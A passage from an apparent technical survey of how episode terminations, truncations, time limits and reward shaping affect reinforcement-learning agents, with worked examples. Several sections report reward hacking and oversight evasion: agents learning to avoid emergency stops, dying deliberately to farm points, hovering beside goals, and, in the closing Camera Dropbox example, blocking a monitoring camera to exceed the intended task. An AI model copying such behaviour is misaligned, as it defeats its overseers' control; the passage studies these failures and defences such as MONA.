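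Thomas and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they fixed C at different values. Higher values led to substantially fewer failures, but the agents' rewards rose more slowly. Massiani and colleagues likewise expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. The threshold depends on facts about the task that the designer rarely knows in advance, so *ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate it during training. The agent tracks the highest and lowest rewards and values it has seen, calculates a penalty from them and uses this as the reward whenever it enters an unsafe state, such as a pool of lava on a grid.

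Even a penalty above the threshold may not prevent every failure by an agent that uses a neural network, because the network can forget the penalty. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) gave agents in two Atari games penalties that exceeded the maximum return for an episode by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. Failures became much rarer but never stopped. Forgetting seems to have caused the remaining failures in Pong. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3.

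Lipton and colleagues found the same problem in a game they designed to be easy. A player stands on a hill and earns more the higher it climbs, but falls off if it goes too far. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network trained on stored experience. It soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began always moving uphill and fell off again. An agent that has stopped falling collects almost no new examples of falls, so they become a tiny share of its training data.

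To address this, the researchers trained a second network to recognise states within a few steps of a past failure. Half of its training examples always came from dangerous states, so that it would continue to recognise them. The agent received a penalty proportional to the danger this network predicted. In the hill game, with a warning distance of 5 steps, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, an agent 5 steps from failure could no longer save the pole, so the researchers increased the distance to 20. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent scored much higher with this method but lost lives about as often as before.

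### The emergency stop

Sometimes a person ends the episode by stopping the agent before it does damage. Developers may then train the agent to avoid being stopped, using a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies this kind of training and separates the effect of the ending from the effect of the reward.

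The main test was Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. A fully trained agent stood in for the human supervisor and pressed the emergency stop whenever the learner's action was worse than the supervisor's own choice by more than a set margin. The learner started with a policy learned by copying demonstrations, and the training method was meant to keep it close to this policy while it learned from the stops.

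In the key experiment, Pronovost and colleagues set the added reward to zero even when the supervisor stopped the learner. Training should have left the policy unchanged. But they marked each stop as a termination, so the learning algorithm counted the value of everything after it as zero. The learner moved away from its original policy to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

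Pronovost and colleagues attribute this to the rewards that an agent can no longer collect once it is stopped. Their training method also includes terms that act as rewards for staying close to the original policy and for keeping some variety in the agent's actions. These terms presumably added up to a positive number in this experiment, since a negative total should have made the agent seek stops instead.

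Their solution is to mark a stop as a truncation, which changes the learning target for that step from −e to

−e + γV(s′)

where e is 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 otherwise. Suppose that carrying on is worth 50 and γ is 0.99. With the truncation, a stop lowers the target by 1, as the designers intended. With the termination, it lowers the target by 50.5, and nearly all of that comes from the ending.

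Truncation also has a theoretical justification here. Training was supposed to change the learner's goals but not its environment, and terminations add endings that the original environment did not have. The experiment was small and used a single simulated task, but it is unusually clean evidence that an ending alone can change an agent's behaviour, because the designers added no reward that could explain the change.

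Truncating an episode gives the agent no information about what it should do instead. In another test, the supervisor intervened only when the spacecraft descended too fast near the ground. Learners trained only to avoid stops did so by staying away from the ground, while learners that also stayed close to their original policy landed successfully. In tests that delayed the stop after a mistake, the success rate of learners trained only to avoid stops fell from 62% with no delay to 1% with a delay of 32 steps. Learners that also stayed close to their original policy succeeded 99% of the time in both cases.

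### An observer who loses patience

Treating an emergency stop as a truncation makes sense when the stop exists only for training. In other tasks, being stopped ends the agent's rewards, as when a passenger takes over from a self-driving car or a customer cancels a subscription. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models such tasks, in which an observer gradually becomes dissatisfied and eventually ends the episode.

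In their model, each action in each state has a hidden cost to the observer. The costs add up over the episode, and the probability that the observer ends it on a given step is

1/(1 + e^(b − total cost))

where b is a constant that represents the observer's patience. With b = 5, the probability is about 0.7% per step at a total cost of 0, 12% at 3, 50% at 5 and 88% at 7. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can make up for an earlier fright. After the observer ends the episode, all further rewards are zero.

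The agent never sees the costs, but it has an incentive to avoid them because it loses its future rewards if the observer stops it. If a car expects another 50 in rewards, raising the total cost from 0 to 3 lowers its expected return by about 5.6 from the added risk of being stopped on the next step alone. A car with only 2 left to collect loses about 0.2, so its incentive to keep the passenger comfortable is weak near the end of a journey. A designer who cares about the passenger's comfort for its own sake would need to add a separate reward for it.

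Learning from these endings is difficult because the step on which the passenger intervenes may not be the one that caused the problem. The same road and speed may also be safe in one episode and lead to a stop in another, depending on what happened earlier. Tennenholtz and colleagues deal with this by adding the estimated total cost so far to the agent's state. They prove that an agent that knows this total can do as well as one that remembers the whole episode.

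The agent estimates the costs by finding the values that make the observed pattern of stops most likely. Steps on which the observer does nothing also suggest that the total cost is still low. The error in the estimated cost of each action in each state shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it. Estimation is harder when the observer is almost certain to intervene or almost certain not to, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of intervention.

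The practical version of the method trains several neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so the agent does not avoid actions just because it is unsure about them. It also discounts future rewards more heavily when a stop is likely. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on simplified Atari games and a driving game, including one test with data on when real people chose to intervene. The method performed significantly better than the alternatives, which included penalizing the agent directly for each stop.

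### Lives, levels and resets

So far, failure has meant that the agent collects no more reward, but in many tasks the agent can continue after failing. A player who loses a life in an Atari game usually has others left. In 2015, DeepMind researchers nevertheless treated each lost life as the end of a training episode when they trained the original deep Q-network on these games. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which reports an attempt to reproduce their work, describes this choice as essential to the network's performance, although the original paper barely discussed it.

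Treating a lost life as a termination sets the value of all later lives to zero, but this often makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose a player expects 30 more points from its current life and 40 from later ones. If losing a life ends the episode, the player's value falls from 30 to 0 when it dies. If the episode continues until the game ends, its value falls from 70 to 40. Without discounting, the drop is 30 points in both cases.

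The two rules give an agent different incentives when its play in one life affects the next. In Breakout, a new life starts with the bricks the player has not yet broken. An agent whose episodes end with each life cannot take this into account, because its return excludes points scored in later lives.

Ending the episode whenever the agent loses a life probably helps because it makes it easier to learn how bad that loss is. The agent gets an exact value of zero for losing a life, instead of having to notice a drop between two uncertain estimates. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a set of recommendations for research with Atari games, says that agents often struggle to learn that losing a life matters when episodes end only with the game. It still recommends ending episodes only with the game, because the benefits of ending them with each life are questionable and an agent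 meant to be general should rely as little as possible on game-specific information, such as the number of lives left.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for reinforcement learning research, compared ending episodes on a lost life with ending them at game over, and found that ending on a lost life improved performance in some of the simpler games. It also cites earlier work in which the same rule worsened performance in other games because agents could not learn the true consequences of losing a life. The framework turns the rule off by default.

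*Observe and Look Further* (2018) points out that ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life makes agents averse to risk. Its own agents learned partly from recordings of an expert who kept playing after losing lives, so their episodes ended only when the game was over or after 50,000 steps.

Failing sometimes earns an agent more reward than continuing would. In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and collects points for eating birdseed. Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learned to die on purpose near the end of the first level. If they timed it right, the game sent them back to repeat part of that level, where they earned more points than they could on the second, which takes a long time to master. If an agent would earn 30 points from the replay and only 10 from the next level, dying gains it 20. Ending the episode whenever the agent loses a life would remove this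 incentive, because points from the replay would no longer count.

A similar choice arises when robots train without separate episodes. A robot that falls may go back to its starting position and continue, with its rewards still adding up. It then loses the difference in value between where it was and where it restarts. If walking steadily has a value of 90 and the starting position has a value of 80, the robot loses about 10 by falling, compared with about 90 if the fall were treated as a termination.

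This robot's task never ends, so adding a constant to every reward should not affect its behaviour, but in practice it can. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested well-known algorithms on 21 tasks with no resets, resets at set points or resets controlled by the agent. The algorithms did worse when all rewards shared a large constant or when the discount factor was very high. One likely reason for the effect of the constant is that the algorithm has to detect the same differences between larger numbers. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the robot's values from 90 and 80 to 190 and 180, which still differ by only 10. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward significantly improved performance on many of the tasks and did not reduce it on the others.

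An agent that can choose when to reset will do so whenever the starting position has a higher value than its current one. A robot stuck in a corner with a value of 60 gains 20 by returning to a start with a value of 80. Somebody may have to pick up a physical robot to reset it, but that effort doesn't affect the robot's reward unless its designer adds a penalty for each reset. The stuck robot would still reset if the penalty were 5, but it would stay in the corner if the penalty were 25.

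## Ending on success

When an agent reaches its goal, the designer can end the episode, let it continue and reward the agent for staying there, or move the goal.

In the corridor, cell 3 is worth 8.1 at γ = 0.9 whether the episode ends at the dock with a reward of 10 or continues with a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays there. If the episode continues, though, the robot must also learn to stay in the dock. A robot that enters too fast and rolls out again after two steps gets only 1.9, instead of the full 10 it would get if the episode ended on arrival.

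If the dock moves to a new spot three steps away each time the robot reaches it, every visit gives a reward of 10 and cell 3 has a value of 8.1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 29.9. The robot now also has a reason to arrive in a good position for its next trip.

Some reward functions give the same return whether the episode ends at the goal or the agent stays there. *DISCOVER* (2025) trains agents to reach distant goals by way of easier ones. It uses a reward of −1 for every step outside the goal and 0 for every step inside it. An agent that stays at the goal therefore collects 0 from then on, which is the same future reward the learning algorithm assigns after termination.

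### Step penalties and goal rewards

A designer who wants the agent to hurry can charge a step penalty until it arrives, or give one reward on arrival and let discounting shrink it with delay. If the agent arrives on step n, a goal reward of 1 returns γⁿ⁻¹, while a penalty of 1 per step returns

−(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = γⁿ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ)

Both returns increase with γⁿ, so they rank all policies the same way, even when arrival times are partly random. This holds if both use the same γ below 1 and only the goal ends the episode.

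The rankings can differ if the designer doesn't discount the penalty, so that the return is −n. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 step half the time and 21 steps otherwise, for an average of 11. The undiscounted penalty favours the first route, with an average return of −10 against −11. A goal reward discounted at γ = 0.9 favours the second, with an average return of 0.56 against 0.39, because arriving 9 steps sooner raises the return by more than arriving 11 steps later lowers it.

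*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) compares a discounted goal reward with an undiscounted step penalty for robots that might get trapped, for instance on steep slopes outdoors or staircases indoors. For example, a short route might take 2 steps but have a 10% chance of trapping the robot for good, while a safe route takes 20 steps. With the discounted goal reward, the short route is worth 0.81 and the safe one 0.14. With the undiscounted step penalty, a trapped robot loses 1 per step forever, so any route that risks the trap has an infinitely negative expected value. The best plan is then one that is certain to reach the goal, if such a plan exists.

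This guarantee holds only if the trap doesn't end the episode. If it did, the short route would carry a total penalty of 2 whether or not the robot fell, and the robot would have the same incentive to fail as the agent beside the pit.

### Reaching the goal for the first time

The two rules also differ in how they affect exploration. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge could need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task just to find the goal. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that the designer can make the problem tractable simply by penalising every action or changing the agent's initial value estimates.

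Suppose a robot must cross a corridor of 20 cells in which any step left sends it back to the start. If it moves at random, it needs 20 steps right in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. With only a goal reward and initial estimates of zero, the robot learns nothing before it first reaches the goal, because all rewards and estimates remain zero. With a step penalty, the estimate for each action it tries drops below the estimates for untried actions, so it tries the alternatives systematically.

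*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives a general rule for an action's first update. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the update lowers the action's estimate when the reward is below (1 − γ)Q₀ and raises it when the reward is above. A reward of −1 with Q₀ = 0 lowers the estimate, and so does a reward of 0 with Q₀ = 10, which is why raising the initial estimates works as well as a penalty. If Q₀ is too low, the agent may keep repeating whichever action it tried first.

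These arguments apply most directly to an agent that stores a separate estimate for each action in each state. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others, so untried actions may not keep their advantage.

### Robots trained with a step penalty

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a step penalty is enough to train neural networks. They began with Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm with two joints moves its fingertip to a target, and compared three versions of it:

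- The guiding version gives a reward of 1 inside the target and minus the distance to the target elsewhere, for 1,000 steps.
- The contact version gives 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time version gives −1 per step and ends when the fingertip reaches the target with almost no speed.

The researchers trained 30 agents on each version with the same algorithm and settings. The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less steadily, but by the end of training they reached the target about three times as fast as the others when it was large and about twice as fast when it was small. They also stayed inside it longer, although they received no reward for staying. With the small target, they outscored the guided agents on the guiding reward.

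The step penalty may not be the only reason the minimum-time agents did better. Only they had to arrive almost at rest, and agents from the other two versions struggled to do this. An agent that has learned to stop will stay on the target longer. Ending the episode on arrival also gives an agent more practice at reaching the target. In a fixed-length episode of 1,000 steps, an agent that arrives after 50 steps would spend the other 950 near the target.

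An agent can learn to reach the goal from a step penalty only if it sometimes gets there by chance. The time limit strongly affects how often this happens. A short limit leaves little time to find the goal, while a long one can leave the agent stuck somewhere uninformative. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained, random policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps under each of several time limits, and found that higher counts were associated with better learning.

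They settled on at least 10 arrivals as the requirement. Their algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains an arrival. They then used this rule to choose time limits for four real robots, which had to learn from camera images:

| Robot and task | Time limit (steps) | Random arrivals in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
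| Franka arm, approach a bean bag | 75 | 12.6 | 60,000 |
| | 150 | 13.0 | |
| | 750 | 7.8 | |
| UR5 arm, reach a red target on a screen | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot, approach a green note | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot, find its charger | 300 | 11 | 160,000 |

The researchers tried three limits for the Franka arm, and with the longest, the arm made fewer than 10 arrivals. All four robots learned their tasks from about one to four and a half hours of experience, not counting resets and charging. On the two arms, the researchers also compared the step penalty with a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies kept the target in view longer but were only marginally faster, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

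In these experiments, an episode continued after the agent reached the time limit. The robot moved to a new starting position, the goal stayed in place, and the penalties kept adding up, with an extra penalty for the reset. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then reaches the goal in 25 steps has a return of −385. If the first timeout had ended the episode, the total penalty for failing could never have exceeded 100. Because the limit does not change what counts as an episode, the designer can tune it to help exploration without changing the task.

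### Hovering beside the goal

Designers often try to speed up learning by rewarding the agent for being close to the goal. This can backfire if the reward is positive and touching the goal ends the episode. An agent that receives r per step beside the goal will touch it only if the reward for doing so is greater than r/(1 − γ).

In the corridor, suppose the robot earns 0.8 each time it enters cell 4 and 1 each time it enters cell 5, while the dock still gives 10 and ends the episode. From cell 5, pacing between the two cells is worth

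(0.8 + γ)/(1 − γ²)

This is about 8.9 at γ = 0.9, so the robot docks. At γ = 0.99 it is about 90, so the robot hovers. A time limit that the robot can observe would only postpone the docking. Without discounting, the best plan would be to pace until just before time ran out and then dock.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem in reward functions written by language models. Bonuses that repeat on every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot build up this way, although it can still change which behaviour is best.

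*Sight Over Site* (2025) reports a similar exploit in a robot that learns to inspect objects. An episode ended with a bonus once the robot reached a position from which it could see its target. The robot also received a positive reward for turning towards the target, and it exploited this by standing still while facing the right way.

Spacecraft docking provides a more detailed case, although the harmful endings there came from safety limits. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) studied a training method that responds to each safety violation by ending the agent's future rewards with some probability. One limit capped the spacecraft's speed at 5 centimetres per second within half a metre of the dock. To succeed, the spacecraft had to hold the right position and angle for 100 consecutive steps. A simulated small satellite obeyed the limits but entered the docking corridor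 in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed a docking.

Arora and colleagues prove that hovering can be the best local strategy in a simplified task where reaching the goal ends all reward. In their real task the goal goes on paying, but the approach carries a risk of termination that waiting outside does not. Suppose that this risk is 30% on every step at the dock, that the method also reduces each reward there by 30%, and that γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 per step at the dock is then worth

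0.7/(1 − 0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 2.3

compared with 100 without the safety terminations. Hovering is better if it pays more than about 2.3% of the dock's reward per step, which matches the threshold in the paper. Agents that trained without these terminations docked more often than any others, though they also broke the limits most often. This supports the explanation that the terminations caused the hovering.

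To fix the problem, the researchers added a second value estimate, which counts 1 for every step in the docking position and ignores the safety terminations. The satellite then completed 79.4% of its dockings. Its compliance with the safety limits fell from 97.1% to 94.5%, entirely because it more often violated a less critical limit on keeping the dock in its line of sight.

### Rewarding progress with potentials

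Another way to prevent hovering is to reward the agent for progress towards the goal and penalize it for moving away. Without the penalty, the agent can collect rewards for the same progress repeatedly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a well-known 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress and learned to ride in circles.

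Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, such as minus its distance from the goal. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, unless the designer knows more about the task.

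The guarantee works because the potentials cancel. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded, but in a task that ends, it depends on where and when the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives this result and concludes that Φ must be zero at every terminal state.

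For example, suppose an agent can choose between an ending worth 10 and one worth 8, with no discounting. The starting state has a potential of 2, and the designer has given the two endings potentials of 0 and 5. The total returns are 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 and 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, so the agent chooses the worse ending. If both terminal potentials are zero, the returns are 8 and 6, so the agent chooses the better ending.

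If the episode continued and the agent stayed forever in an absorbing state with a potential of 5, it would receive an extra reward of 5γ − 5 on each step. At γ = 0.9 this is −0.5 per step, or a discounted total of −5, which cancels the potential the agent gained on arrival. The problem arises because ending the episode removes these later penalties and lets the agent keep the gain.

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the extra reward on the final step to zero, but the agent may then choose an ending because of the potential of the state just before it, since the extra rewards sum to γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁) − Φ(s₀). Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential works without discounting, provided that every episode ends, but with discounting it favours particular episode lengths. At γ = 0.9, a shared potential of 5 adds 3.6 to the return of an episode that ends after 3 steps and only 0.6 to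 one that ends after 20.

The same condition explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to each reward is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ), including terminal states, whose potential should be zero.

### Zero potential at bad endings

Episodes that end in failure also need a final potential of zero, which can produce strange rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee without breaking decorations. At γ = 0.9, breaking a decoration ends the episode and earns an extra reward of 0.9 or 1.0, depending on whether the agent already has the coffee. The best policy stays the same, because an agent that waits earns an extra 0.09 or 0.1 per step, which adds up to the same discounted total over time. But early in training, an agent has not yet learned the value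 of waiting, so the immediate reward may lead it to break decorations.

Müller and Kudenko describe a related problem. Shifting the potentials of all nonterminal states by a constant can help an agent explore, but it can also make every ending look good or every ending look bad early in training. They also show that the incentive to end at the goal rather than elsewhere has to come from the task's own reward, because potentials cannot supply it.

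Setting the terminal potentials to zero also removes some guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if the task rewards only reaching the goal, every finite episode that misses it then has the same return, no matter how close the agent came. Individual steps still earn different rewards, which an algorithm can use if it updates after every step but not if it compares only whole episodes. The paper's method leaves the terminal potentials in place.

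### Learned potentials and truncated episodes

Many newer methods learn the potential during training, for example from the agent's own value estimates. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned potential will not necessarily be zero at terminal states, so the designer has to impose this explicitly. One way is to use the termination signal again:

γ(1 − terminated)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can change during training and still cancel, as long as the algorithm adds and subtracts the same number for each state. If an agent gains 5 on entering a state and loses 7 on leaving it, the difference of 2 remains in its return. This can happen when an algorithm stores old experience and later updates only one of the two potentials in each stored step.

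Bahrpeyma also warns that adding a constant to a learned potential affects training in tasks that end. At γ = 0.99, raising every nonterminal potential by 10 lowers the reward for an ordinary step by 0.1 and the reward for the final step by 10. In theory the best policy is unchanged, but endings look much worse to an agent that is still learning.

The right potential to use at a truncation depends on what the learning algorithm does next. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is correct if the algorithm counts only the rewards before the cut. If the potential there isn't zero, the return depends on the potential of the state the agent happened to reach, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) also notes.

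An algorithm that follows Pardo and colleagues and bootstraps from the last state should keep that state's real potential. The extra rewards lower the value of each state s from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so the target at the truncation is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential of the last state cancels out of the target. For example, let r = 0, γ = 0.9, V(s′) = 20, Φ(s′) = 5 and Φ(s) = 4. The correct target is 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14. If the designer sets the potential of the last state to zero in the extra reward but the algorithm still bootstraps from the learned value of 20 − 5 = 15, the target falls to 0.9 × 15 − 4 = 9.5. The agent would then learn to avoid states with a high potential near the time limit, although those states may be closest to the goal.

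## Time limits that are part of the task

In some tasks, only the reward an agent collects before a deadline counts. The best action then depends on both the agent's position and the time left. Suppose each move along the corridor gives the robot a reward of −1, standing still gives 0 and reaching the dock still gives 10. From cell 3, the dock is three moves away. With three or more steps left, going there gives an undiscounted return of 10 − 3 = 7. With two steps left, the robot can't arrive in time, so it should stand still.

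### Adding the clock to the value

With a time limit of T steps, the return from time t stops at the limit:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹r_T

This sum is finite even at γ = 1, so the designer doesn't need a discount factor, although many use one anyway. The value becomes V(s, T − t), the return the agent can expect from state s with T − t steps left. After a step that gives reward r and leads to state s′, the learning target is

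- r, if the step ends the episode for any reason, including the time limit
- r + γV(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

When the time limit is part of the task, the time left is part of the state, so a five-cell corridor with a limit of 100 steps has 500 states instead of five. Pardo and colleagues use the term *time-awareness* for letting the agent observe the remaining time. If the limit never changes, the time since the start gives the same information, and an agent with a memory could count the steps itself. Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with showing in 1997 that the clock is important in reinforcement learning, but found that later researchers and the designers of popular test tasks had largely overlooked it.

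### Contradictory lessons about the same state

An agent that can't observe how much time is left has only one value estimate for each state. For the same action in the same state, the target is r + γV(s′) in the middle of an episode but only r on the last step. The estimate settles somewhere between the two and is wrong in both cases.

The size of the error depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for balancing a pole, never drops it and has a limit of 1,000 steps. The true values are:

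| Steps left | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that can't observe the time has to use a single number in place of each column. At γ = 0.99, the average over the episode is about 90, which is within 10 of the true value on more than 800 of the 1,000 steps. At γ = 1, the average is about 500, which is off by roughly 500 at both ends of the episode.

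To this agent, timeouts look like random endings, and how often they seem to happen in a given state depends on its own behaviour. If it stays in its starting state for the whole episode, one in T of its steps there seems to end the episode, but if it always leaves at once, none do. The targets for a state can therefore change whenever the policy changes, even though the task stays the same.

### Waiting until the last moment

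Pardo and colleagues designed a two-state task, the Last Moment problem, that an agent can't solve without a clock. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap, and every further step there costs 1. With k steps left, jumping returns

1 − (k − 1) = 2 − k

We can find the best plan by working backwards from the deadline. With one step left, jumping returns 1 and staying returns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping returns 0, while staying lets the agent jump on the next step for 1. With three steps left, jumping returns −1, while waiting until the last step to jump still returns 1. The agent should therefore wait for T − 1 steps and then jump.

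Without a clock, the agent can't tell one step in state A from another. If the limit is 10 steps, an agent that always jumps does so immediately and gets a return of −8, while one that never jumps gets 0. Jumping at random doesn't help, because early jumps lose more reward than well-timed ones gain. The agent therefore does best by staying in A, where it never receives the task's only positive reward.

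In their Queue of Cars problem, behaviour changes more gradually. A car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit in time. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode.

Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, there is no discounting and the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queueing only 50%. With two steps left, the agent can queue now and overtake later if it has to, for a success rate of

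0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

Overtaking immediately gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so queueing is slightly better. The collision risk is worth taking only on the last step, when the agent has no more chances to advance safely. An agent farther from the exit has to start overtaking earlier.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Agents that were given the time left learned to adjust their risk-taking to both that time and the distance left. The others could only learn a fixed probability of queueing or overtaking in each slot, and different training runs settled on different poor probabilities.

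### Simulated robots with and without a clock

For a broader test, the researchers trained PPO agents on 19 standard control tasks, most with a limit of 1,000 steps. On each task, they compared agents with and without the remaining time as an extra input, using 10 random seeds per version. The extra input improved performance and stability on many of the tasks.

At γ = 0.99, agents without a clock often did as well as agents with one at first but then stopped improving, for example on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. These robots fall early in training, so they rarely reach the time limit until they have learned to stay upright. As the agents improved, they therefore encountered more contradictory targets. The gap was larger at γ = 1, where agents without a clock often failed drastically, as expected from the table above.

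The clearest differences in behaviour appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns an alive bonus and a reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, agents with a clock learned to hop efficiently and then throw themselves forward just before time ran out, which gained them extra distance. At γ = 1, an agent without a clock learned to stand still and collect its alive bonus. Its value estimates were unreliable, so it may never have learned that hopping was worth the risk of losing that bonus.

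Later evidence mostly supports these 2018 results. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) changed only the value estimate. Their network predicts an average future reward per step, multiplies it by the discounted time left and adds a correction for the state. If it predicts 3 per step with 10 steps left and no discounting, the estimate is 30 plus the correction. This outperformed the standard version of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and compared well with feeding the time directly into the value network. Since only the value estimates used the time left, the improvement probably came from more consistent learning targets rather than from tricks like the last-second dive.

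*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports that adding the remaining time to the agent's observations greatly affected performance. The experiments used simulated robots trained with PPO and SAC, another common algorithm.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence that time limits may matter less. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, they trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare many design choices. Changing how the algorithm handled episodes cut off by the time limit made no apparent difference to performance. They suggest this is because the limit was long, at 1,000 steps, and conclude that long limits need no special handling. But they didn't test whether the agent benefits from knowing how much time is left, so their result doesn't directly contradict the others.

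Pardo and colleagues list several reasons why agents without a clock often do reasonably well. The limit may be so long that agents hardly ever reach it, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide most of the error. An agent may also rarely see the same state at different times, or its observations may contain clues to the time, such as how far it has travelled. Networks with a memory can use such clues too, but the researchers argue that providing the time directly is simpler and makes the agent's behaviour easier to diagnose.

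### Ruinous one step later

The diving Hopper loses no reward because the episode ends before it would fall, just as the racing car loses none by crossing the finish line on course for a wall.

Suppose a robot earns 3 per step by hopping steadily, or 5 once by diving, after which it stays on the ground and earns nothing more. With one step left, diving is better by 2. With two steps left, diving immediately returns 5, while hopping once and then diving returns 8, so the robot should hop first. Without a deadline, steady hopping is worth 300 at γ = 0.99, so diving would reduce the return by 295.

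Diving at the finish line is the right behaviour for a sprinter, but in a robot that has to work again tomorrow it shows a fault in the task specification, because the designer has given no value to anything that happens after the time limit. Hiding the clock from the agent is a poor remedy, since the learning targets still contradict each other and the agent may be able to infer the time anyway. If the task really continues past the limit, the designer should treat the limit as a truncation.

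A designer who keeps the deadline could also penalize the robot for ending in a bad condition. In the example, a penalty of more than 2 for ending the episode in a fall, or in a state from which a fall is certain, would make the last-second dive reduce the robot's total reward.

### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Ignoring later rewards can also be useful, because an agent has no incentive to begin a harmful plan if its rewards come too many steps later to count. A fixed deadline has this effect only near the end of an episode, but a designer can produce it throughout the episode by limiting how many future rewards count towards each action.

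Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea at Google DeepMind as a defence against *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, such as tampering with a test and then passing it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on

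rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. In ordinary training, the estimated value of the next state provides this foresight. In MONA, the overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results.

To train neural networks this way, the researchers let each episode run normally, then split the recording into one-step episodes and add the overseer's approval to each reward. The agent still acts over many steps, but the learning algorithm treats every step as the last. They prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but nothing later. It can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises and rewards each useful step.

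### A camera that ends the episode

In Camera Dropbox, one of their tests, an agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

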